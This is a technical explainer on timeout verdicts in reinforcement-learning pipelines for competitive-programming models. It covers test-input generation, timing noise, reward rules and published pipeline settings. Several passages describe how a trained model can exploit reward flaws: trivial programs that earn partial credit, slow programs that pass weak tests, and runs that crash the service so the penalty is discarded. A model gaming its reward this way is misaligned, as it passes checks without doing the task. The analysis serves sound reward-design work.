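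The benchmark results fit this explanation. With a 10-second limit, the 7B model trained only for correctness solved 44.2% of the problems, and a version trained to rank in the fastest 30% of human solutions solved 40.6%. When Chambon and colleagues tightened the limit to 0.1 seconds, the scores fell to 30.6% and 29.6%. The version trained for speed never scored higher, so the timeouts on these tests did not reveal that its programs were usually faster. In direct timing of each model's median passing program, the version trained for speed was faster on 68.5% of the problems that were not draws.

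### Inputs that are large but easy

A test input can be large and still not expose a slow algorithm. He et al. give the example of adding up the distances from all nodes to the root in a tree with n nodes and a length on every edge. A naive program walks from each node up to the root, adding the edge lengths one by one, so its running time is proportional to n × d, where d is the depth of the tree.

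In a randomly generated tree, d grows only like log n. With 200,000 nodes, the naive program needs a few million steps and finishes in a small fraction of a second. If the same number of nodes form a single chain, the average node is 100,000 edges from the root, and the program needs about 2 × 10^10 steps. At 10^8 steps a second, that takes 200 seconds, so the program times out.

HARDTESTGEN is a method for generating both kinds of test. It prompts a language model, GPT-4o in the main experiments, for inputs of increasing difficulty:

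- Short inputs that the model writes directly, modelled on the examples in the problem statement. The prompt limits them to 300 characters.
- Random inputs over the whole permitted range, including very large ones. The model writes a program that generates them. If a problem has a few possible kinds of answer, such as yes or no, it writes a separate generator for each.
- "Hacking" inputs aimed at particular flawed programs. The model first describes some brute-force or otherwise flawed solutions, then works out when they would fail or time out, and writes generators for those situations.

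Large generated inputs can break a problem's rules, so the model also writes a program that checks them against the stated constraints. Up to eight human solutions then compute the outputs. A problem's tests are kept only if two solutions agree on more than 90% of the inputs. Without such checks, tests can use invalid inputs or reject correct solutions. Chambon and colleagues cite a finding from the CodeContests+ project that only 67.1% of the mutated tests in the original CodeContests were valid inputs. In more than 4,000 problems, the tests rejected nearly all correct submissions.

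To evaluate their tests, He and colleagues sampled programs from three language models on 1,253 problems and obtained the correct verdicts from Codeforces or official AtCoder tests. Precision is the share of programs passing the generated tests that were also accepted under the correct verdicts. Recall is the share of accepted programs that passed the generated tests. The table shows averages for programs by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. In TACO, another public dataset, a language model wrote test inputs directly.

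| Tests | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 51.6% | 86.0% |
| TACO | 61.0% | 79.0% |
| HARDTESTGEN, short inputs only | 42.4% | 92.3% |
| With random inputs over the full range | 64.7% | 92.0% |
| With hacking inputs as well | 79.2% | 91.7% |

Each step towards larger and more targeted inputs raised precision considerably, and recall hardly fell, so the larger tests rejected few acceptable programs. They helped less on human submissions, where TACO's precision was slightly higher than HARDTESTGEN's (81.5% against 79.1%). He et al. attribute the difference to slow programs. Programs that exceeded the time limit made up 30.0% of the incorrect programs from the three language models, but only 14.9% of the incorrect human ones. The precision figures count wrong and slow programs together, so they don't show how well the tests detect slow programs alone.

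He and colleagues also tested the effect on training by training Qwen3-4B twice on the same 5,000 or so problems with a binary reward, once with TACO's tests and once with their own. On 105 LiveCodeBench problems, the original model solved 38.5% with one attempt. Training with TACO's tests lowered this to 37.0%, and training with their tests raised it to 39.4%. With ten attempts, the scores were 56.2% for the original model, 57.1% with TACO's tests and 64.8% with theirs.

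The ten-attempt gain over TACO is eight problems out of 105, and the single-attempt gain is equivalent to fewer than three. The new tests also caught more wrong answers, so the improvement can't be credited to large inputs alone. LiveCodeBench's own tests are small, so these scores would barely reflect any gain in efficiency.

### Faults that official tests miss

Even a contest's complete official tests miss some faulty programs. Users of the Universal Online Judge can look for inputs that break accepted programs, a practice known as hacking. *Beyond the Verdict* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a benchmark that includes 1,046 submissions hacked after passing the standard tests.

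Deng and colleagues trained a model called Arbiter to find these inputs. Arbiter receives a problem statement and a program, but no official tests or reference solution. It can run experiments in a sandbox before it predicts a verdict, such as a timeout. If it predicts a failure, it must also write a generator for an input that would cause it. A separate judge checks that the input obeys the problem's rules and that the program fails on it.

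A valid input of this kind proves the program faulty even if the official tests accepted it, and Deng and colleagues report two such cases. Arbiter found a working counterexample for 50.7% of the 1,046 submissions that had passed the standard tests. These faults include wrong answers as well as timeouts, but gaps in the tests affect efficiency as much as correctness, because a slow program fails only if a test triggers its slow behaviour. A training pipeline that copied a contest's tests and time limit exactly would therefore still accept some programs that are too slow.

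A tool like Arbiter can't certify that a program is efficient, because failing to find a counterexample doesn't prove that none exists. But it can supply new tests aimed at the programs a model actually writes, whereas tests generated from the problem statement alone may miss the slow methods the model tries.

### Saving compute without losing the check

Large tests slow down training. In the experiments by Chambon and colleagues, adding the generated tests made a training run about 25% longer. Engineers can save time by running only some of the tests or by dropping the largest, but either can remove the efficiency check.

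Suppose a problem has N tests, of which b are large enough to stop a slow program, and the pipeline picks k at random. The chance that it picks none of the large ones is

C(N − b, k) / C(N, k)

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k tests out of N. With 100 tests, 5 of them large, a random choice of 10 misses every large test 58% of the time. If the whole rollout group shares the same 10 tests, a slow program that gives right answers then earns full reward. If each program gets its own random selection, two identical slow programs can earn different rewards, which adds noise to the comparison within the group.

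Dropping large tests removes the check more systematically. If the numbers in the closest-numbers problem have nine digits, each takes ten characters, including the space after it. A cap of 100,000 characters then excludes every list longer than about 10,000 numbers. The direct method handles 10,000 numbers in one second, so it finishes every remaining test within a two-second limit.

Chambon and colleagues tried a cap of this size in one training configuration. Its p30 score was 9.5%, compared with 10.4% for a configuration that instead dropped tests on which human solutions averaged more than two seconds. They suggest that the cap removed some of the pressure to write efficient programs. The evidence is weak, because the capped configuration also used a stricter half-second time limit, and the gap is within the variation they found between repeated runs.

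Picking the longest inputs is safer than picking at random. In the example with 100 tests, the ten longest would include all five large ones. The number of runs per program would stay the same, but each run would take longer on average. The selection should still include a few short tests because they often cover edge cases.

However, input length is an imperfect guide to running time. Chambon and colleagues found a strong correlation (at least 0.9) between the two in only 42.6% of problems. Choosing test inputs by length can fail in the tree problem, because a chain and a random tree with the same number of nodes produce inputs of about the same length. Timing an efficient reference solution doesn't distinguish them either, because it takes roughly as long on both.

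Engineers can find the decisive tests by running a program known to be too slow, as contest judges do when they calibrate a limit, and keeping the tests on which it times out. They need to do this only once per problem, before training starts. These tests protect against the slow methods the engineers tried, but other slow methods may time out only on different tests.

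## What a timeout verdict says about a program

A timeout establishes only that the run lasted longer than the limit, and that can happen for very different reasons.

### Six causes of a timeout

Suppose the closest-numbers problem has a test with 200,000 numbers and a limit of two seconds. The direct method is correct but would take 400 seconds. A buggy version, such as one that skips the last number in the list, would take just as long and may return a wrong answer. A program whose loop counter never advances would run forever.

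Memory can also be the real problem. A program that stores every difference before picking the smallest needs room for about 2 × 10^10 values, or 160 GB at 8 bytes each. If it stores 10^8 values a second, it reaches a memory limit of 4 GB after five seconds. A two-second time limit stops it first, so the verdict is a timeout.

The remaining two causes, false timeouts and service faults, lie outside the algorithm. In a service fault, the system that runs the tests breaks down, for example because a machine crashes or a connection drops, and the training software stops waiting and records a timeout.

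| Cause | Result with much more time | Other clues |
|---|---|---|
| Correct but slow algorithm | Right answer, eventually | Small tests pass, and running time grows steeply with input size |
| Slow program with a bug | Wrong answer, eventually | Often none |
| Endless loop | Another timeout | May occur on small tests too |
| Exhausted memory | Memory error | Memory use keeps climbing |
| False timeout | Right answer, often soon after the limit | A second run may meet the original limit |
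| Service fault | Whatever the program normally returns | Unrelated programs fail at the same time |

The size of the test on which a program times out is a clue to the cause. Zheng and colleagues sort each problem's tests by input size and stop at the first failure, so a program that they label a resource-limit failure, meaning that it exceeded the time or memory limit, has passed every smaller test. This makes a slow algorithm more likely than an endless loop, but some bugs affect only large inputs.

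### Running the programs for 100 times as long

To see how these failed programs would do with more time, Zheng and colleagues reran them with 100 times the time budget. Models had written the programs in three settings. In pure reasoning, the model thinks in text and then writes its program. In tool use, it can also run pieces of Python along the way, and in agentic coding it works in a terminal. Each setting had six versions of the model, which differed in the size of the tests used in training.

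The table combines the six versions in each setting, using counts worked out from the published percentages.

| Result of the longer run | Pure reasoning (863 programs) | Tool use (702) | Agentic coding (622) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed every test | 36.6% | 23.4% | 27.7% |
| Wrong answer | 3.2% | 5.0% | 3.7% |
| Ran out of memory | 7.2% | 10.4% | 8.4% |
| Still timed out | 48.4% | 57.3% | 54.8% |
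| Other | 4.5% | 4.0% | 5.5% |

Individual versions varied more. Between 16% and 40% of their failures passed every test, 5% to 14% ran out of memory and 42% to 68% timed out again. (One sentence in the paper's appendix puts the passing share at 27% to 40%, but the table beside it goes down to 15.9%.)

The longer run showed whether the program was right or wrong in 738 of the 2,187 cases, and 88% of those programs were right. Those programs could all finish within the longer time limit, so the proportion may be different for the rest.

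Zheng and colleagues treat a pass in the longer run as confirmation that the program is correct but algorithmically slow. A pass does confirm that the program gives the right answers on these tests, but it doesn't show that the algorithm is slow, because the same group includes programs that needed 1.05 times their limit on a busy machine and programs that needed 90 times their limit. The running times from the second run would help separate the two.

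The programs that timed out again are harder to interpret. With 100 times as much time, a quadratic program can handle inputs only ten times larger. The direct method could handle about 140,000 numbers in 200 seconds, so with 200,000 numbers it would time out again despite being correct. This group can therefore contain correct programs, buggy ones and endless loops, and waiting longer can never prove that a loop is endless.

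When given more time, some of the programs that had timed out ran out of memory instead of finishing. Zheng and colleagues point out that existing work usually counts such programs as timeouts, and so treats them as slow but possibly correct.

This kind of check takes too much processor time for routine use in training. Suppose 100 programs in a batch of 1,024 time out at two seconds, and half of them use the full 200 seconds when rerun. Those 50 reruns alone take 10,000 seconds of processor time, or almost three hours.

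### What the language-model judge decided

Zheng and colleagues gave every unresolved program to a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. These programs had timed out again, run out of memory or ended in the "other" group, which appears to consist of sandbox errors. The model labeled each program several times as either logically correct but naive or containing a correctness bug. The researchers used the majority label and reviewed disagreements by hand.

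Across both stages, 5% to 32% of the original resource-limit failures turned out to be correctness failures. When the versions in each setting are combined, the share was 17% for pure reasoning, 12% for tool use and 24% for agentic coding.

Most of these reclassifications depend on the language model's judgments. Of the 379 programs that ended up as correctness failures, 86 gave wrong answers in the longer runs. The other 293 must have come from the second stage, where the model reported a bug in about a fifth of the 1,449 programs it assessed. Using several votes protects against inconsistent answers, but not against a mistake the model makes every time. One way to measure its accuracy would be to test it on the 738 programs whose correctness the longer runs had already settled.

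Every program received one of two labels, but the labels don't separate some causes of failure. The scheme has no category for endless loops or service faults. If the model classifies a program's logic as correct, the program counts as a resource-limit failure whether it ran out of memory or only needed more time.

These programs still counted as failures after reclassification, because they had all exceeded their original limits. The new labels therefore change the explanation of the models' failures but not their solve rates. Zheng and colleagues found that models with fewer resource-limit failures had more correctness failures, and that this pattern looked almost the same with either set of labels.

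In all three settings, the reclassified share was highest for the version trained on the full set of tests, at 20% to 32%. These versions produced only 69 to 104 resource-limit failures each, so the figures are uncertain. But the result suggests that the meaning of a timeout depends on the model that wrote the program. As a model learns to avoid simple slow methods, a larger share of its remaining timeouts may come from programs that are also wrong.

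### Why noise matters only near the limit

A program's running time varies even on the same input. Chambon and colleagues found that the ranking of unchanged code shifted by an average of 41.2 percentage points on training machines, where the code competed with text generation and the software that coordinates the rollouts.

A program's ranking can move that far without a large change in its running time. If half of the human solutions finish between 0.06 and 0.09 seconds, an extra 0.03 seconds can move a program from ahead of that half to behind it. The same delay changes a timeout verdict only if it pushes the run past the limit.

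Suppose the limit is two seconds and the measurement error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 100 milliseconds, the top of the 10 to 100 millisecond range that Chambon and colleagues discuss for short tests.

| Usual running time | Chance of a timeout |
|---|---|
| 1.0 s | almost 0% |
| 1.8 s | 2% |
| 1.9 s | 16% |
| 2.0 s | 50% |
| 2.1 s | 84% |
| 2.2 s | 98% |
| 4.0 s | almost 100% |

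Noise of this size matters for programs within about 0.2 seconds of the limit, but it can't affect the comparison between sorting, at 0.035 seconds, and the direct method, at 400 seconds. The risk of a timeout grows with the number of tests. A program that usually takes 1.8 seconds on each of ten tests has a 21% chance of timing out on at least one, if the errors are independent.

A busy machine can cause much larger errors because it slows the whole run. At half speed, every program that normally takes more than one second exceeds a two-second limit. If slowdowns reach a factor of s and the time limit is L, programs that normally take between L/s and L can time out. Competing jobs delay a program but rarely speed it up, so these slowdowns mostly cause false timeouts rather than slow positives.

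Chambon and colleagues saw a few verdicts change while building DMC-Optim. Adding tests to a problem should never increase the share of solutions that pass all of them, but this share rose on 2 of the 257 problems they examined. They attributed the increases to random variation in timeouts when they reran the solutions.

### Drift between sessions

Repeated runs can average out random errors, but not drift, which makes every program slower or faster for a whole period. Chambon and colleagues moved the tests to a separate cluster of processors that isolates each run. Running times there varied little over short periods, but times stored from earlier sessions still matched new ones poorly, with a rank correlation of 0.54 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation).

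They corrected for the state of the service with an affine formula, which has the form

t_now ≈ a + b × t_stored

Here a is a fixed delay and b is a change in speed. The correction raised the rank correlation to 0.96. Shifting and scaling all times in the same way would leave their order unchanged, so the correction matters when a comparison mixes times from different sessions. This happens, for example, when a pipeline ranks a new program against human solutions that it timed earlier.

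The same approach failed for the training machines when Chambon and colleagues used 36,660 pairs of measurements to predict times on the separate service from local times. The cross-validated R² was negative, so the predictions on held-out data were worse than guessing the average. Competition for the processor was evidently too irregular for a formula to correct.

Drift also changes how strict a fixed limit is. If a = 0.05 seconds and b = 1.2, a program that used to take 1.7 seconds now takes 2.09 and exceeds a two-second limit. Raising the limit to 0.05 + 1.2 × 2 = 2.45 seconds restores the original standard. To know a and b, engineers have to keep timing the same reference programs, which uses some of the service's capacity.

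Chambon and colleagues evaluate models by shuffling the tests from all problems and models together, so that drift affects every model in roughly the same way, and they include human solutions for calibration. During training, they discard samples more than 30 training steps old and never reuse old rewards, because results arrive over a longer period. They report that the age limit improved scores by 5%, although fresher samples can also help for reasons unrelated to timing. For a pass-or-fail limit, it makes sense to test a whole rollout group at about the same time, since the advantage depends on comparisons within the group.

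### Making verdicts more reliable

Isolated execution, which Zhao and colleagues also use, addresses the cause of much of the noise, but it requires additional hardware, some of which sits idle when few programs are waiting. It also can't guarantee steady times, because programs may still share memory bandwidth or a network connection. Chambon and colleagues found that the state of their separate service could vary under load.

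Whether a program times out can also depend on which clock the limit uses. Wall-clock time is the time from the start of a run to its end, while CPU time counts only the periods when a processor is working on the program. Suppose a program needs 1.2 seconds of computation but shares a core equally with another job. It takes 2.4 seconds of wall-clock time and about 1.2 seconds of CPU time, so a two-second limit gives a false timeout if it is measured in wall-clock time but not if it is measured in CPU time.

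CPU time also has weaknesses. It still rises when other jobs slow memory access, and it barely rises while a program sleeps or waits for input that never comes. A judge that uses CPU time therefore needs a looser wall-clock limit as well, to stop programs that hang. Zhao and colleagues use wall-clock time, which is safer in their set-up because each running program can have its own core.

Comparing CPU time with wall-clock time helps explain a timeout. If a run reaches its wall-clock limit after using almost two seconds of CPU time, the program was computing, either slowly or in an endless loop. If it used only 0.1 seconds, it was probably waiting for a processor, for input or for a faulty service.

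Some benchmarks count processor instructions instead, which avoids much of the timing noise. Chambon and colleagues object that this moves away from actual running time. Two programs can execute the same number of instructions and still differ in speed, for instance because one waits longer for data from memory.

Rerunning only borderline programs takes less compute than running every program several times, but the judge has to identify which ones are borderline. If it stops every program at exactly two seconds, it can't distinguish a program that needed 2.01 seconds from one that needed 400. The judge could let programs continue to three seconds and rerun those that finish between two and three. This adds at most one second to each run that times out, plus the time for the reruns.

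With the error distribution used above, a program that usually takes 1.9 seconds fails all three of three independent runs only 0.4% of the time. But accepting the best of three runs raises the chance that a 2.1-second program passes from 16% to 40%. This matters little when the slow method needs many times the limit. The reruns should happen later or on another machine, because the same busy machine is likely to give the same result.

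### Keeping service faults out of the reward

A service fault contains no information about the program, but scoring it as a failure can still change the model. Suppose all eight programs in a rollout group are correct, but a crash causes one to receive a reward of 0 instead of 1. If all eight had received 1, the group would not have affected the update. The crash lowers the mean to 0.875 and raises the standard deviation to 0.33, so the affected program gets an advantage of −2.65 and the others get +0.38. The update then discourages a correct program. A complete outage would do less harm, because all eight programs would get the same reward and the group would again have no effect on the update.

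Dividing by the standard deviation makes this worse because it enlarges the effect of a single unusual reward. Chambon and colleagues say they leave the division out partly to avoid giving too much weight to a problem where one timing fluctuation creates an isolated difference. Without the division, the affected program's advantage is −0.875.

Even rare faults can cause many correct programs to fail, since a program has to pass every test. If each run has a 0.1% chance of a fault and a problem has 120 tests, about 11% of correct programs fail because of faults.

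The alternative is to record service faults separately and leave the affected programs out of the group before computing the mean. In the example, the seven remaining rewards are equal and the update is zero, as it should be. This discards some of the model's samples, and it requires a service that reports its own errors separately from program timeouts. Regularly running a small program with a known answer can also reveal when the service is at fault.

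Exclusion creates a loophole if programs can cause the faults themselves. A program that fills a machine's memory may crash the service before any limit stops it. If the pipeline discards that run, the model never receives a lower reward for the behaviour. A memory limit for each sandbox makes this less likely. Zheng and colleagues' agentic models worked in sandboxes with limits of 1 to 8 GB. The pipeline can also retry the program on another machine. If the second run completes, its result replaces the fault. If the program also crashes the second machine while other programs run there normally, the pipeline should count it as a failure.

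## Timeout as failure: the usual rule and what pipelines disclose

Under the usual training rule, a program that exceeds the time limit on a single test, whatever the cause, loses the whole reward, just as it would for a wrong answer. *NousCoder-14B*, Nous Research's report on training a 14-billion-parameter model for olympiad-style problems, describes a typical version. A program earns 1 if it passes every test supplied with the problem, and −1 if, on any test, it gives a wrong answer, runs for more than 15 seconds or uses more than 4 GB of memory.

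The problems have hundreds of tests on average. A program that passes 299 of 300 tests and times out on the last gets the same −1 as a program that prints nothing.

### Why engineers choose the binary rule

Treating a timeout as a failure matches the standard used in programming contests. Nous Research describes contest problems as tasks whose solutions must pass the tests within time and memory limits, so a program that is too slow hasn't solved the problem. Benchmarks such as LiveCodeBench also count only programs that pass every test, so the model trains on roughly the same criterion as the benchmark scores its developers later report.

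Engineers also want to avoid rewarding unfinished work. One example is DeepCoder-14B-Preview, a model that the open-source project Agentica and the company Together AI released in 2025. According to *Open, Compact Code Generator*, a DeepLearning.AI article about the release, the team rewarded only complete passes so that the model would not learn to exploit flaws in the reward.

Suppose a problem asks for a yes-or-no answer and half of its tests have the answer "no". A program that always prints "no" earns 0.5 under a pass-rate reward without solving anything, and a model can learn to write such programs. Under the binary rule, they earn the failure value. Similarly, a brute-force program that passes the small tests but times out on the large ones earns partial reward under the pass-rate rule and the failure value under the binary rule.

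The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) similarly recommends basing the reward on running the code whenever tests are available, and using other signals only to make rewards less sparse, while keeping them in line with the final test results. One method it covers, Posterior-GRPO, also scores the model's reasoning, but adds that score only if the code works.

These safeguards apply only to programs that fail a test. A slow positive still collects full reward, because it passes everything the judge runs.

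The binary rule can also save computing time, because the judge can stop at the first failure, whereas a pass-rate reward needs the result of every test. If a program loops forever on each of 200 tests with a 15-second limit, running them all takes 50 minutes of processor time, while stopping at the first failure takes 15 seconds. Nous Research notes that a judge can run the three to five hardest tests first, guessing their difficulty from their length, and skip the rest if one fails. The company considered this for a design with a separate container (an isolated environment) for every test, but settled on one container per program because starting so many containers was too slow and expensive.

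### Limits and rewards in published pipelines

Published training descriptions vary in how much they disclose about time limits. The table compares DeepCoder and NousCoder with three other projects. *Magistral* (2025) describes how Mistral, a French AI company, trained its first reasoning models. In *RLEF* (2024), Gehring, Zheng and colleagues at Meta trained Llama models to revise their programs after seeing test results. In *DRIVE* (2025), Zhu, Cai and colleagues at Tencent studied which contest problems to train on.

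| Pipeline | Limits per test | Relation to the official time limit | Tests used | Language | Reward for a timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepCoder, as described in *Open, Compact Code Generator* | 6 to 12 s | Not stated | The 15 with the longest inputs | Not stated | No reward |
| Nous Research | 15 s, 4 GB | One cap for all problems | All supplied tests | Python | −1 (a pass earns 1) |
| *Magistral* | 4 s, 300 MB | One cap for all problems | 20 chosen at random, the same for the whole group | C++ among others | Loses the 0.9 for correctness, keeps the 0.1 for format |
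| Gehring and colleagues | Official limits, otherwise 10 s and 1 GB | Used where the dataset has one | All public and private tests | Python 3.10 | −1 (a pass earns 1) |
| Zhu and colleagues | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

Zhu and colleagues write that contest solutions must run efficiently within strict computational constraints, but they don't give the constraints they used. They say only that test cases drive the rewards. Without the time limit and the programming language, nobody else can work out which slow programs would have passed.

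Shared software doesn't necessarily fill such gaps. Nous Research adapted its grader partly from rLLM, a training library whose documentation describes a code reward of 1.0 if all tests pass. The time limit is an optional setting, and the documentation gives no default. A team could therefore name the library and reward function it used without disclosing the time limit.

Among the pipelines that disclose their limits, the number of seconds is a poor guide to strictness because some languages run faster than others. NousCoder's limit is 15 seconds and Magistral's is 4, but NousCoder writes Python. At 10^8 steps a second, a C++ program using the direct method for the closest-numbers problem can process about 20,000 numbers in 4 seconds. If Python is 16 times slower, the same method can process only about 9,700 numbers in 15 seconds and about 5,000 in 4 seconds. A model that can choose its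 language therefore has a reason to use C++ for problems that need a lot of computation.

The memory limits differ even more, from 300 MB to 4 GB, and they can also rule out inefficient programs. For example, a C++ program that stores the difference between every pair of numbers, using 8 bytes per difference, would exceed 300 MB at about 8,700 numbers, well before the 4-second limit would stop it. With 4 GB, it could handle about 31,600 numbers before running out of memory.

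The official time limit matters less in Gehring and colleagues' pipeline than the rule suggests. In the CodeContests validation and test sets they used, every problem specifies a memory limit but only a few specify a time limit, so most of their evaluation ran under the default of 10 seconds. When they used an official limit, they applied it to Python without extending it, which can be much stricter than the contest was for C++ programmers.

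Choosing tests at random weakens the efficiency check. If 5 of a problem's 100 tests are large enough to stop a slow program, Magistral's 20 random tests miss all five 32% of the time. DeepCoder selects the 15 longest tests, which would include all five if the large tests are also the longest. According to The Decoder's *DeepCoder-14B matches OpenAI's o3-mini performance with a smaller footprint*, each DeepCoder problem had at least five tests, and this selection applied to problems with many tests.

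NousCoder and DeepCoder trained on the same 24,000 problems but test programs differently. DeepCoder allows less time than NousCoder on the tests most likely to be slow, so a quadratic program that needs 13 seconds on the largest test would fail in DeepCoder's pipeline and could pass in NousCoder's. NousCoder runs every test, so it is more likely to catch a wrong answer on a short, unusual input.

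The published scores don't show which rule works better. DeepCoder's score on LiveCodeBench rose 7.6 points, from 53.0% to 60.6%, and NousCoder's rose 7.1, from 60.8% to 67.9%. But the two teams started from different models, used different versions of the benchmark and allowed responses of different lengths. LiveCodeBench's small tests would also hide most differences in efficiency.

For DeepCoder, Luo, Tan and colleagues kept only problems whose official solution passed all the tests. This check removed problems with faulty tests. If they ran the check under the training time limit, it also removed problems whose official solution was too slow.

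### Earlier rewards that graded failures

Some early work on reinforcement learning for code gave different rewards for different kinds of failure. Le and colleagues used four reward values in CodeRL, and *Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) adopted the same four.

| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| The program doesn't compile | −1.0 |
| It compiles but causes a runtime error | −0.6 |
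| It runs but fails a test | −0.3 |
| It passes every test | +1.0 |

The reward values rise with progress towards a working program, starting with code that compiles. None is specific to timeouts, so the reward for a timeout depends on whether the testing software records the stopped program as a runtime error or as a failed test.

Suppose a rollout group contains three correct programs that are too slow, four fast programs that give wrong answers and one that doesn't compile. If a timeout counts as a runtime error, the average reward is −0.5. With the GRPO formula, the wrong programs get an advantage of +0.85, the slow ones −0.43 and the one that doesn't compile −2.13, so the update favours fast wrong answers over slow right ones. If a timeout counts as a failed test, the slow and the wrong programs all get +0.38, so the update favours code that compiles, regardless of whether it is correct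 or fast.

CodeRL predates GRPO and compares each program with a baseline program instead of a group average. The order of the four values would have the same effect with this baseline. Le and colleagues also trained a critic model to predict which of the four results a program would get. The critic had no category for timeouts either, so its predictions could not separate slow programs from the other failures.

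In a blog post on CodeRL, Salesforce AI Research reports more efficient programs and fewer timeouts, but credits a procedure used after training, in which the model can regenerate its program using the critic's scores and the results of the example tests. Any gain from this procedure therefore isn't evidence for the four reward values.

Later work moved to simpler rewards. Gehring and colleagues describe an experiment in which Xu and colleagues (2024) used a binary reward on CodeContests and improved results substantially. Xu and colleagues also started from a stronger model specialised in code, so the improvement can't be credited to the reward alone.

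### What the rule costs on hard problems

When the model rarely solves a problem, the binary rule often gives it nothing to learn from. If each program passes with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that all G programs in a group fail is

(1 − p)^G

and in that case every advantage is zero.

| Chance that one program passes | All 8 programs fail | All 64 programs fail |
|---|---|---|
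| 1% | 92% | 53% |
| 2% | 85% | 27% |
| 5% | 66% | 4% |
| 12.5% | 34% | 0.02% |

Large tests make this problem worse because they reduce p. Suppose half of a model's programs for a problem give right answers, but only one in 25 of those uses the fast algorithm. With small tests, p is 50%, and a group of eight almost never fails completely. Adding a large test could teach the model to write efficient code, but it lowers p to 2%, so 85% of groups fail completely and provide no training signal.

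Zhu and colleagues trained a model with standard GRPO on 175 LiveCodeBench problems, using eight programs per group, and sorted the problems by the model's initial success rate. The model improved fastest on problems with medium initial success rates and barely improved on those with low rates. When they trained on only four problems, the success rates on two of them rose from 15.6% and 22% to about 80% within 60 steps. The rate on the third rose from 12% to 36.7%, and the rate on the fourth stayed at 12.5%.

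Groups in which every program fails can't fully explain that last result. At a success rate of 12.5%, about two thirds of groups of eight contain at least one passing program, so the model received a signal but still failed to improve. Zhu and colleagues also don't disclose their exact reward or separate timeouts from wrong answers. Their results show that models struggle to learn hard problems from test results, but not how much of the difficulty comes from time limits.

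To address this, they added a second stage of training that generated many more programs for the hardest problems, 64 to 80 each. The full method raised the average solve rate on 33 Codeforces problems from 11.5% to 18.2%, while training only on the broad set of 9,000 problems gave 10.2%. The second stage both generated more programs per problem and focused on hard problems, so these results don't separate the two effects, and 33 problems is a small sample. In a separate experiment on a single problem, generating more programs did speed up learning. Using 64 programs per problem takes eight times as much generation and testing as using eight.

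Other teams avoid updating on groups with no signal. Mistral drops them when it forms a batch. Agentica says discarding them during training, as *DAPO* does, adds a lot of running time, so the DeepCoder team filtered a subset of the problems by difficulty beforehand. Nous Research found that its starting model consistently solved around 10,000 of its 24,000 problems. Those 10,000 also produced no signal and could be removed in advance.

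Filtering saves compute, but it can remove the problems that matter most for learning to write efficient code. If a model writes only direct solutions, the filter drops a problem with large tests as unsolvable and one with small tests as too easy. It keeps only problems the model already passes sometimes.

Even when a group contains a passing program, the binary rule gives every failure the same reward, so the update discourages a correct but slow method as strongly as code that can't run. When Zheng and colleagues reran timed-out programs with more time, about 30% passed every test.

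Whether this is a fault depends on how the model would respond to credit for slow programs. It might progress from them to faster ones, or it might keep writing them because they earn reward. Pipelines with partial credit, covered in the next section, run that risk. An alternative is to give the model more information about a timeout but no more reward.

### Telling the model that its program was too slow

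Gehring and colleagues kept the final reward binary but gave the model up to three attempts at each problem. After each attempt, the software runs the program on the public tests, which are the examples in the problem statement. If any fail, the model receives a message listing each failed input with the reason: the expected and actual output, an error trace, a note that execution took too long, or a note that memory ran out. The model then writes a new program with the problem, its earlier attempts and the messages in its context.

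The conversation ends when a program passes all the public tests or the attempts run out. The software then also runs the last program on private tests. The model earns +1 if that program passes every test and −1 if it fails any. The only other reward is a −0.2 penalty for a response without valid code, which Gehring and colleagues added after the model produced invalid code in non-final attempts during early experiments. The messages leave out the private tests so that the model can't earn the reward by copying expected outputs into its program.

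One of their published examples shows a timeout message working as intended. The task is to find the largest remainder of a divided by b, where a and b are integers between l and r and b is no larger than a. The model's first program used an almost correct formula and gave one wrong answer. Its second tried every possible b, which is correct but would have taken about two minutes on a public test with r close to 10^9. After receiving the message that execution took too long, the model wrote a third program with a formula that needs only a few steps. For any b above half of r, dividing r by b leaves a remainder of r − b, so the best b is the smallest integer above r/2, or l if l is larger. This program passed the public and private tests.

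The next table gives the share of 165 CodeContests test problems that each model solved with up to three attempts and feedback between them.

| Model | Before training | Trained with one attempt per problem | Trained with up to three attempts and feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.5% | 10.9% | 16.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 27.5% | 32.9% | 40.1% |

(In two places the paper's text gives 38.0% instead of 40.1% for the larger model.)

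Part of the gain comes from the feedback itself, not just from having three chances. With three independent attempts and no messages, the 70B model trained on feedback solved 30.3%, about ten points less than with feedback. The 8B model solved 9.7%, down from 11.8% before training. When Gehring and colleagues replaced the messages with ones from unrelated problems, the models repaired their programs much less reliably. Before training, the models often resubmitted the same program despite a message pointing out the error.

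In another experiment they trained the 8B model with three attempts but no messages, and it solved only 10.9% of the test problems. That version also had to write all three programs even if an earlier one passed the public tests, so the lack of messages may not account for the whole difference. Because the experiment removed every kind of message at once, it doesn't show how much the timeout message alone contributes.

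After training, both models gave fewer wrong outputs on the first attempt but exceeded the time limit more often. In later attempts, they recovered better from every kind of error, including timeouts.

Part of the increase may be harmless, because a model that learns to write correct but slow programs in place of wrong ones will produce fewer wrong outputs and more timeouts. But the reward rule may also encourage slow first drafts. Gehring and colleagues compute the advantage of an attempt as the total reward from that attempt onwards minus the reward a second network predicted for it. Suppose the model solves a problem 30% of the time, so its expected reward is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. Its first program times out and its second passes. Leaving aside a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point, the first program gets an advantage of +1 − (−0.4) = +1.4, although it failed. The update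 makes that slow program more likely, because it came before a success and the timeout carried no penalty of its own.

This is reasonable if users will run the model with test feedback, since a slow draft can be a useful step. It is less suitable for a model that has to get the program right the first time.

The method also depends on public tests demanding enough to expose slow programs. CodeContests problems in the validation and test sets have between one and seven public tests, with a median of one, and contest examples are usually small. If a slow program passes them, the conversation ends. The program then times out on the private tests, and the model receives −1 with no message or further attempt. The remainder problem avoided this because its example contained a number close to 10^9, which takes only a few characters to write. An equally demanding example for the closest-numbers problem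 would need a list of many thousands of numbers.

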